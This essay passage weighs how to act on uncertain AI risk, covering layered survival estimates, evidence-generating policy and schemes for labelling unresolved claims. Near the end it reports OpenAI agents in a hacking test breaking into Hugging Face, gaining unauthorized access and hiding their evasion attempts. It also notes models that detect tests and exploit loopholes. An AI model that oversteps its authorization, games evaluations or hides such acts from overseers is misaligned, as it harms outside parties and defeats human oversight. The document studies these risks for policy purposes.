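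Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score.

That number is so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different questions. If both answered the same ones, about a thousand would usually be enough, provided the events' true probabilities were spread evenly below 1%. The cautious forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen, but only about five would. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right, though, that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

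Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion is harder to defend. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they also call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commented on their essay that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident in that judgment either, and that policies should also help if the risk is high.

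Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. Their view is a judgement that a false alarm would be worse than a missed risk, or at least harder to justify to the people it affects. People can reasonably hold it, but it doesn't follow from the lack of good probabilities.

### Estimating the risk in layers

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to make such estimates easier to inspect. They list four ways in which humanity could survive:

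- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity (alignment).
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to destroy humanity (oversight).

Each is a layer of protection, and disaster happens only if all four fail. Its probability is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues think this approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain which layer will hold.

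Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the layers may depend on each other. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseer is aligned. Suppose half the promising methods of oversight need aligned AI. If alignment has failed, those methods fail too, and the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The probability of disaster rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. Counting a successful ban as a third kind of oversight raises the probability to 10.4%.

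The objection is to filling in 50% whenever one has no idea. As Grossi acknowledges, it doesn't refute the formula. The formula already uses the probability that oversight fails *given that* alignment has failed, so a careful user would have allowed for the connection. Grossi's own numbers have a similar weakness, because they depend on how one divides up the methods. If only one method in four needed aligned AI, the same reasoning would give 7.8%.

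Grossi's more serious objection is that there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If together they have a 50% chance of saving humanity, the original 6.25% risk falls to about 3.1%. But if there are four separate ways, each with a 50% chance, it falls to about 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a number or even a range.

The layers are still useful for testing how confident someone is. With four equally reliable layers, the probability of disaster falls below 0.1% only if each layer has a more than 82% chance of holding after the earlier ones have failed. An optimist who doubts that any layer is that reliable could appeal to unknown ways of surviving instead, but couldn't describe what they were relying on.

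Grossi also points out that trying to avoid the risk can change it. Suppose an accident leads to a ban on advanced AI, and research funding disappears. If someone builds a powerful AI anyway, people will have to oversee it with outdated methods. A failed ban could therefore leave humanity in more danger than no ban.

### Cluelessness

Someone who can't tell whether attempting a ban would make extinction more or less likely faces what philosophers call cluelessness. They have no grounds to say whether attempting the ban would have better long-run effects than not attempting it.

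In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves separated simple cases from complex ones. Holding a door open for a stranger is a simple case. It might change whom the stranger meets, and through that, who is born a century later, but we have no reason to expect these distant effects to be better than those of letting the door shut, so we can ignore them. In a complex case, there are real reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. The ban is a complex case because it might prevent a catastrophe or leave people unprepared for one.

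Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, took the problem further in a 2021 paper by representing deep uncertainty as a set of probabilities instead of one. Under the rule Mogensen considers, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in the set. Suppose a ban would cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points if it held and raise it by one point if it failed. Attempting the ban would then lower the risk only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of holding. If the evidence supports any chance from 20% to 60%, attempting the ban and not attempting it are both permissible.

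Making the ban slightly more effective wouldn't settle the choice. If it cut the chance of catastrophe by 2.1 percentage points instead of two, both options would still be permissible. Mogensen applied the same reasoning to charity and concluded that funding malaria nets is no longer clearly better than granting the wishes of sick children once we count the unknown long-run effects of each.

Cluelessness about long-run effects does not favor waiting over acting. Delaying a ban has unknown long-run effects too, so someone who is clueless about the effects of the ban is equally clueless about those of the delay. Cluelessness is also a bigger problem for some measures than for others. A worldwide ban could change science, politics and the economy in many ways at once. Identity checks for virology questions have fewer plausible ways to affect the distant future, and their unforeseeable effects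 look more like those of an everyday act such as holding a door open.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that policymakers face the same evidence dilemma as Google DeepMind's researchers. Measures introduced too early may do harm and become entrenched, while waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also stated that a sudden leap in capabilities could make a risk impossible to reduce.

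The UN panel reached the same view in its July 2026 preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is coming. Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A government that waits for conclusive tests could therefore end up with less reliable tests than it has now.

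Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding a lot of evidence favours inaction, mainly because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily find and remove a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler prejudice tends to remain. And technology companies fund or employ many AI researchers.

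Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence of AI risk with earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain and climate change, in which companies called for more research to delay regulation. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony on smoking beside a 2024 letter opposing a California AI bill and challenge readers to tell them apart. The comparison shows that people can misuse the demand for evidence, but not that they are doing so now.

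High standards of evidence also have advantages. Courts refuse to hear rumours about a defendant, even though some are true, because hearing them would lead to more wrongful convictions. Science likewise excludes a lot of reasonable speculation so that people with very different starting beliefs can accept its results. If governments began to act on speculation, they might adopt harmful policies, such as vaccine bans, before they wrote careful rules for AI.

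Waiting for evidence delays action. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from the carbon dioxide released by burning coal, but scientists took most of a century to reach a consensus. There is less time with AI, because the tools change while researchers are still studying them. METR ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers somewhat slower. When it tried again with tools from later that year, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they submitted because they didn't want to work without AI. This made the new data less reliable, so METR had no proper replacement for the first result by the time it was out of date.

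Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules, since these help people understand the risk.

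### When is waiting worth it?

Suppose the credence in a hazard is 0.05, and the loss is 50 from a miss and 1 from a false alarm. The credence is above the simple threshold for acting, because acting now has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, while never acting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.

A developer could also wait for a study that will show for certain whether the hazard is real, with no protection in the meantime, and then act only if it is. The only loss is the harm done during the wait. If s is the share of the total harm that would fall in that time, the expected cost of waiting is

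0.05 × 50 × s = 2.5s,

which is less than 0.95 only if s is below 0.38. Waiting is therefore better than acting now if less than 38% of the harm would fall during the wait.

If the harm would be spread evenly over ten years, it would be worth waiting up to 3.8 years for the study. But if the developer published the model's weights while waiting, most of the harm might become unavoidable immediately, and acting first would then be better.

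The 38% depends on the cost of a miss, which people often don't know:

| Cost of a miss | Waiting is better than acting now if |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Always |
| 50 | Less than 38% of the harm falls during the wait |
| 500 | Less than 3.8% of the harm falls during the wait |

Two people with the same credence can thus disagree about whether there is time for another study.

Real studies can also be wrong. Suppose the study detects a real hazard 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Waiting is then better only if less than about 20% of the harm occurs during the wait.

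A weak study may not be worth waiting for. If a study with a 36% chance of detecting a real hazard, about as weak as the laboratory trial of novices, found nothing, the credence would fall from 5% to about 3.4%. That is still above the threshold for acting, which is about 2%, so the developer should act whatever the study finds.

A developer can often take a precaution while waiting for evidence, although these calculations treat acting and waiting as alternatives. Suppose the study takes two years, and both the harm and the burden of the precaution are spread evenly over ten. A precaution that the developer drops if the study finds no hazard has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Waiting two years without it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Temporary protection is better here, provided the developer does drop it if the study finds no hazard. If the precaution is hard to undo,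 as a new law might be, most of its burden comes at the start and waiting looks better.

### Evidence-generating policy

Governments can also get the evidence sooner. Suppose the last example had no temporary protection, and half of the harm would occur before anyone knew whether the hazard was real. Waiting would cost 1.25, more than the 0.95 for acting now. If a reporting rule that cost 0.05 provided the answer when only a tenth of the harm had occurred, waiting would cost 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, less than acting now.

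Measures like this, which mainly produce information about a risk, are called evidence-generating policy. Bommasani and colleagues recommended several of them to California's governor as a response to the evidence dilemma:

- **Transparency.** Developers publish information about their safety and security practices, their tests before release and the effects of their models.
- **Access for outsiders.** Independent researchers can test models, with legal protection for doing so.
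- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees can report dangers without losing their jobs.
- **Adverse event reporting.** A government body collects reports of harm from AI systems in use, much as medical regulators collect reports of side effects.

Bommasani and colleagues base their case for outside checks partly on history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on smoking, and oil companies had internal documents on the risks of climate change. The researchers don't claim that AI companies have the same motives. They describe their approach as "trust but verify", which means using companies' knowledge while checking their claims.

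Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures of the same kind, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments and documented procedures for shutting models down. They explain that voluntary records aren't enough because lawyers advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, since a worried engineer's email can lose a lawsuit. When Casper and colleagues compared governments in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one.

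People who disagree about the risk can often agree on these policies because neither side has to concede anything about how dangerous AI is. In 2024, an article with Bommasani as first author called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues criticized it as vague. The California report nevertheless recommends many of the measures they favour.

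Critics worry about the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that paperwork is a light burden compared with a ban. Critics also worry that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen because the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is fair, as long as someone also collects evidence about benefits and about hazards that failed to appear, since a system that records only harms would make false alarms more likely. Governments can reduce this danger by setting in advance the conditions for changing a rule, including conditions for relaxing it.

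Adverse event reporting works best for hazards that begin on a small scale. If AI companions make lonely people lonelier, doctors and families can report it long before it affects most users. A catastrophe without smaller warnings would produce no reports until it was too late. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people could predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do before seeing one explode. But physicists had a reliable theory of how such a bomb would work, and nobody has one for loss of control over AI. Until researchers have a better theory or more trustworthy tests, a developer who waits for evidence about such a hazard needs some protection against it.

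## How research communities could classify unresolved claims

Whether a developer provides that protection depends partly on how researchers describe the hazard. Many just call it "uncertain", so an official can't tell whether nobody has studied it, good studies conflict, or the studies agree and people are arguing about what to do.

A useful label would describe the state of the evidence, the consequences of each possible error, and the decisions the claim can support while it remains unresolved. Researchers seldom specify those decisions. The laboratory trial of 153 novices found no significant benefit from chatbots. A company could cite that result as a reason to remove its filters, although the trial was too weak to justify doing so. A label could have marked the result as good enough for planning further trials, but not for removing a safeguard.

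### Labels in climate science, cancer research and medicine

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates its findings on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Likelihood expresses a probability in words, so "very likely" means at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high.

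Rating likelihood and confidence separately would help with AI forecasts. After the laboratory trial, forecasters' median probability of a large man-made outbreak in 2028 was 0.2%, which is in the range climate scientists call "exceptionally unlikely". But the middle half of the forecasters' earlier answers had spanned a factor of 200, so confidence in the number would be low, and climate scientists would probably not have used such a reassuring phrase.

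Neither scale includes the harm an error would do. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should still pay attention to improbable outcomes with large impacts, and reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern. In 2021, for example, the IPCC warned with low confidence that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC probably included that warning because it was concerned about missing a real danger, but readers can't tell this from the label "low confidence".

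The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, grades the evidence that something can cause cancer. Things in Group 1 do cause cancer in humans, those in Group 2A probably do, and those in Group 2B possibly do. Group 3 means "not classifiable". This may only mean that the studies are too few or too poor, but people often take it to mean safe.

IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence for a hazard, but many people misread them as ranking the size of the risk. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also includes tobacco, and some news reports concluded that bacon was as dangerous as smoking. In its explanation, IARC cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco.

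People could easily make the same mistake with AI. A finding that a model can give dangerous instructions in a test is like an IARC classification, because it shows that a hazard exists. It doesn't show how many people the model will harm, which depends on who uses the model and what other obstacles they face.

Many medical panels use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence from very low to high. Evidence from randomized trials starts high and most other evidence starts low, and panels lower the rating for problems such as bias or imprecision. A panel assessing the novice trial would probably lower its rating twice, once for imprecise estimates and once for outdated models. Most other evidence about AI risk would start low. Bommasani and colleagues point out that medicine can give priority to randomized trials because its scientific foundations are stronger than those of AI.

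Under GRADE, a panel rates the recommendation separately, as strong or weak. A strong recommendation usually needs good evidence. But if a patient on a blood thinner is bleeding into the brain, the panel can strongly recommend a drug that reverses the blood thinner, even though the evidence that it helps is weak, because the patient may otherwise die. The panel makes a weak recommendation when well-informed patients would make different choices.

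| Scheme | What it grades | Does it record the cost of each error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPCC | Confidence in a finding and, separately, its probability | No, though stakes influence which findings authors report |
| IARC | Evidence that something can cause cancer | No |
| GRADE | Certainty of the evidence and, separately, strength of a recommendation | Partly, because panels weigh benefits against harms and consider how much people's values differ |

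GRADE is the best of the three models for AI because it separates the evidence from the decision and allows for disagreement about values. However, it works best when a panel can list a treatment's outcomes and the patient bears most of them. Neither is true of a decision to release a general-purpose model.

### How AI researchers sort risks

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI risks, sorts them into deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. These groups depend on how the harm arises, so one group can include claims with strong evidence and claims with weak evidence. Under misuse, for example, the survey found that media reports of harmful incidents involving AI-generated content have increased substantially since 2021. But it found too little data to establish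 whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI in cybersecurity.

Bengio and colleagues describe the state of the evidence for each risk in prose and avoid specific policy recommendations. This helps governments with different values use the same survey, but nobody has to state the consequences of an error. The UN's scientific panel also sorts its findings by subject. Xinhua lists seven domains, including economic implications, security and human rights.

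*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) comes closer to helping someone decide what to do next. It sorts problems by whether scientists lack a consensus, whether AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or whether everyone agrees on the right practice but companies carry it out badly. Each calls for a different response, since more research won't help a company that ignores what it already knows. But the paper classifies problems with managing risk rather than claims that a risk exists.

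### Five types of safety claim

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, classify the claims themselves. NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences. They argue that in AI safety, the more depends on a claim, the harder it usually is for outsiders to check. Their proposal, from May 2026, covers five main types of claim:

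| Type | Example | What others need to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the scoring rules and the model version |
| Alignment | Training reduced toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the tests and the original model |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above a threshold | The test protocol, and the threshold with the reasons for it |
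| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get around its rules | The attempts, the rules and the scoring method |
| Risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The method, its scope and the assessors' qualifications |

Authors would list every such claim in a paper and say how much of the supporting material they can share. A claim can have full support if they publish the material, and strong but qualified support if they show it only to a confidential panel. If they can't show it to anyone, readers may treat the claim as context, but not as a reason to release a model.

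Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary paper on a model called Frontier-7B. The paper's main claim, that the model falls below a danger threshold, relies on 2,400 prompts that only a confidential panel may see. Another claim, that 90 days of monitoring showed no increase in incidents, relies on material that outsiders can't check, so it can't help justify a release.

This improves on "uncertain" because it limits what people may do with a claim. But the limit depends on who can see the evidence, not on how good it is. A company could publish every detail of a badly designed test. Vishwarupe and colleagues also grade claims by consequence, from low to "governance-defining", but the grade measures how much depends on a claim, not how bad each error would be.

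All five of their examples are reassuring, so the tiers mainly guard against misses. But the lowest tier could also cause misses, because it also bars authors from using restricted evidence to show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. A laboratory that found a serious hazard with tests too dangerous to share could present its warning only as context.

To limit abuse, the proposal would let reviewers reject an author's choice of tier and would exclude from the confidential panel anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years. But few people are qualified to sit on such a panel, and many of them have ties to the companies whose claims they would review. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore start with at most five papers per conference cycle.

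### Navaie's code for safety research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a broader code with eight principles:

1. Publish the plan, code, data and tests, or document why not.
2. Report all results, including failures, and declare conflicts of interest.
3. Match the strength of each claim to the evidence.
4. Have an independent team try to reproduce or break the result.
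5. Keep data and models in a durable form that others can cite.
6. Make adversarial testing routine, and publish the critiques.
7. Keep a register of what remains unknown.
8. Separate speculation from fact.

Each paper gets a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of the eight principles. The requirements increase with how heavily people rely on a claim. An exploratory idea needs little more than a label as conjecture, a list of unknowns and a statement of conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify a release or a law has to meet all eight principles.

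Some material is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the code sets out four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee would decide what to withhold, sign its reasons and set a date for reviewing them. Its public log would list the kinds of material withheld and the reasons, without revealing the material itself.

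Navaie also ran a pilot to measure how far current research falls short, checking ten AI safety papers for five practices. Nine discussed their limits in substance, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for that last result is 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

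That conclusion is probably right, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Navaie alone scored the papers, and the interval doesn't account for errors of judgement. A paper also can't cite a replication done after it comes out, so the pilot shows only that these papers lacked outside verification when they came out. Someone may have checked them since. A larger study is under way, with at least 30 papers and two people scoring each.

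Navaie then applied the full scoring guide to eight influential papers and reported agreement between scorers of 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, the second scorer read only three of the eight papers, which left 24 scores to compare. The papers were also not a random sample.

Navaie writes that independent verification scored "near zero" in every group of papers, but the published averages are between 0 and 1, or about 0.6 across the eight papers. A score of 1 means the original team ran strong checks but nobody outside it did. Keeping a register of unknowns did score zero throughout. This fits the pilot, since a paragraph on limitations is much easier to write than a structured list of what could prove the claim wrong.

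The eighth principle also has two definitions. In the list of duties, it means separating speculation from fact. In the scoring guide, it requires researchers to explain what a claim does and doesn't imply, when people may rely on it and what would change it. The second definition closely matches the part of a label that researchers usually leave out.

Navaie's code treats missing a real risk as worse than raising a false alarm. It puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who says a system is safe, because a catastrophe could be irreversible. This makes sense for claims about losing control of AI, but it doesn't help when people disagree about which error is worse. Applying the code to AI companions would assume that missing a risk is worse without giving an argument for it.

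### Finding the premise people disagree about

A label could also show what kind of disagreement keeps a claim unresolved. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined disagreements across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They then used the models to compare optimists' arguments with pessimists' and look for the premises where the two sides first diverged.

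| Where the disagreement begins | Existential risk | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal beliefs | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Research on how quickly capabilities appear might help settle this disagreement, but a survey of their values would not.

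In the debate over AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, more than in the other two debates, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. In one comparison, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that a companion can reduce measured loneliness, but he questions whether people should want that relief from a machine.

The method is limited because podcast guests are an odd sample of experts and language models did most of the sorting. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but this check did not cover the later comparison of arguments.

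Koçak and colleagues studied arguments about whether AI is dangerous, so their results also don't show that people agree about the costs of error. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about how much medical progress to give up for a 1% reduction in the risk. To find that disagreement, someone would have to apply the method to arguments about a particular measure.

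### A class for unclear costs

None of these schemes has a class for claims where the costs of being wrong are unclear, and no other published scheme seems to have one. The classification below is a new, untested suggestion. It sorts claims by the state of the evidence and by what people know about those costs.

The evidence on a claim is *leaning* if it favours one side but leaves an important gap, *conflicting* if it supports opposite readings, and *sparse* if hardly any of it is direct. Costs are classified for a named action, because they change with the action. They are *known* if all plausible estimates lead to the same decision, *disputed* if people value the same effects differently, and *unknown* if the effects themselves are too unclear to support a decision. None of these cost classes requires an exact number.

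| Evidence | Costs known | Costs disputed | Costs unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaning | Doctors who rely heavily on AI lose some of their skills | | |
| Conflicting | | AI companions make lonely people lonelier | Chatbots materially help novices make a virus |
| Sparse | | Some current AI system is sentient | |

The claim about doctors rests on early clinical evidence, which The Standard also reports. Hospitals can respond by having doctors practice regularly without AI. This would waste some staff time if the claim is false, but if it is true and hospitals do nothing, patients will get worse care whenever the AI fails. Hospitals can estimate both outcomes well enough to start now, using the ordinary comparison of expected losses.

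The proposed action on AI companions is to ban them for adults. Researchers can report the evidence, but they shouldn't say that science requires a ban, because people disagree about how to weigh comfort and choice against protection. A legislature could still pass the ban, as long as it was open about the values behind its decision.

For the claim about novices, the action is to require identity checks for detailed virology help. In the earlier worked example, the plausible range for the harm included the point at which the decision reversed. A trial period is reasonable because a developer can easily undo it. Such a claim cannot justify an irreversible step in either direction, whether a permanent ban or the publication of a model's weights. If this rule applied only to restrictions, people could use "unknown" as an excuse for doing nothing.

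For the claim about AI sentience, the action would be to give AI systems a legal right not to be switched off. The costs are also partly unknown, but the claim belongs under "disputed" because the two sides want to protect different beings, and better estimates wouldn't change that.

Evidence about whether a claim is true can move it from one column to another, even if nobody learns more about the costs of being wrong. In the earlier example, where estimates of the cost of a miss ranged from 5 to 500, the costs count as unknown at a credence of 0.05 but as known at 0.2, because at 0.2 every estimate favours acting.

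### Gaming, stigma and false neutrality

A company that dislikes a restriction could try to move the claim behind it into the last column by adding an extreme estimate. Suppose a panel has a credence of 0.1 in the claim, so that acting is better if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Nine members put the ratio between 12 and 60, and the tenth member, who has ties to the company, puts it at 2. Because the estimates now lead to different decisions, the classification changes from "known" to "unknown". Campaigners could do the same with a very high estimate.

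The panel could check whether the class changes when it drops the highest and lowest estimates. Here the class goes back to "known", because every remaining estimate is above nine. But the person who gave an outlying estimate is sometimes the only one who has noticed something, so the panel should publish the reasons behind each estimate it drops. It could also choose claims for independent checking by lottery, as in Navaie's code, so that authors can't predict which ones will be checked.

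People can also manipulate a classification by choosing which action the panel considers. A company that wants to avoid identity checks could ask the panel to classify a total ban, whose costs are much harder to agree on, and then cite the label as if it applied to every restriction. Panels should therefore classify both the measure under discussion and the mildest one that might work.

Stigma is harder to prevent. IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, and thousands of people later cited this in lawsuits, although American regulators concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. A label could harm an AI product in the same way, even if it means only that the costs of being wrong are unknown. The label "sparse" could also harm researchers if it made studying machine sentience sound foolish. Including the named action and a review date in the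 label would help, but newspapers would probably leave both out.

A scheme like this can also look more neutral than it is. If nine specialists out of ten agree, labeling the claim "conflicting" gives the tenth too much weight. Tobacco companies benefited from this kind of false balance when they presented the harms of smoking as an open question. The label should include roughly how many informed people take each side. Somebody still has to decide who counts as informed, and no classification can make that choice neutral.

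Even an accurate label favours whatever happens by default while the claim is unresolved. A model already on sale stays in use, while an unreleased model may continue to be delayed. Stating this default would at least make people less likely to mistake it for a scientific finding.

### Reclassifying a claim after July 2026

One example is the claim that AI agents will act beyond their authorization on real systems. Before July 2026, the public evidence for it was leaning. Agents had broken rules in artificial tests, but sceptics could reasonably ask whether they would do so elsewhere. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI and METR each published a report on the attack in August.

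The agents had been working on an internal test called ExploitGym, and Hindustan Times reports that they used stolen or compromised credentials. The UN panel reviewed the case in September. According to Sada El-Balad's *مع انطلاق أسبوع الجمعية العامة.. لجنة أممية تحذر من تراجع فاعلية ضوابط*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some gained unauthorized internet access and hid their attempts to get around the tests.

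One well-documented case is enough to establish that something can happen, but not how often it will. The original claim runs several different claims together, so a panel would have to split it before reclassifying it:

| Version of the claim | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some agents will act beyond their authorization on a real system | Leaning | Established |
| Agents will often do so in ordinary use | Sparse | Still sparse |
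| People can't reliably stop agents that do so | Sparse | Leaning |

The second version changes little because the setting was so unusual. These agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so OpenAI had asked them to break into systems, though not into Hugging Face. An agent that books flights isn't asked to break into anything. The 1,200 agents also aren't 1,200 independent observations, because they shared messages and could copy one another.

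The third version is about loss of control, which the UN panel defines as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI eventually stopped the agents, but the panel rightly argues that this is no assurance that people can reliably control such systems. The failure to contain these agents is some evidence for the claim, but it doesn't show that stricter isolation would also have failed, or that more capable agents would escape it.

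The reports also left some doubt about why the agents did it. Hindustan Times describes them as looking for answers to the test, whereas METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them. Hiding the answers better might prevent attacks aimed at finding them, but it would do little about agents that investigate whatever system is judging them.

Whether the established version of the claim is enough to act on again depends on the action. Having outsiders check that a hacking test is isolated before it starts would take some time and money, while another breach would harm people who never agreed to take part. Those costs are known well enough to require the check now. A general ban on autonomous agents would need support from the second or third version of the claim, and the ban's costs are both disputed and unknown. The second version's label could change once companies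 report how many tasks their agents carried out as well as how many times the agents broke the rules.
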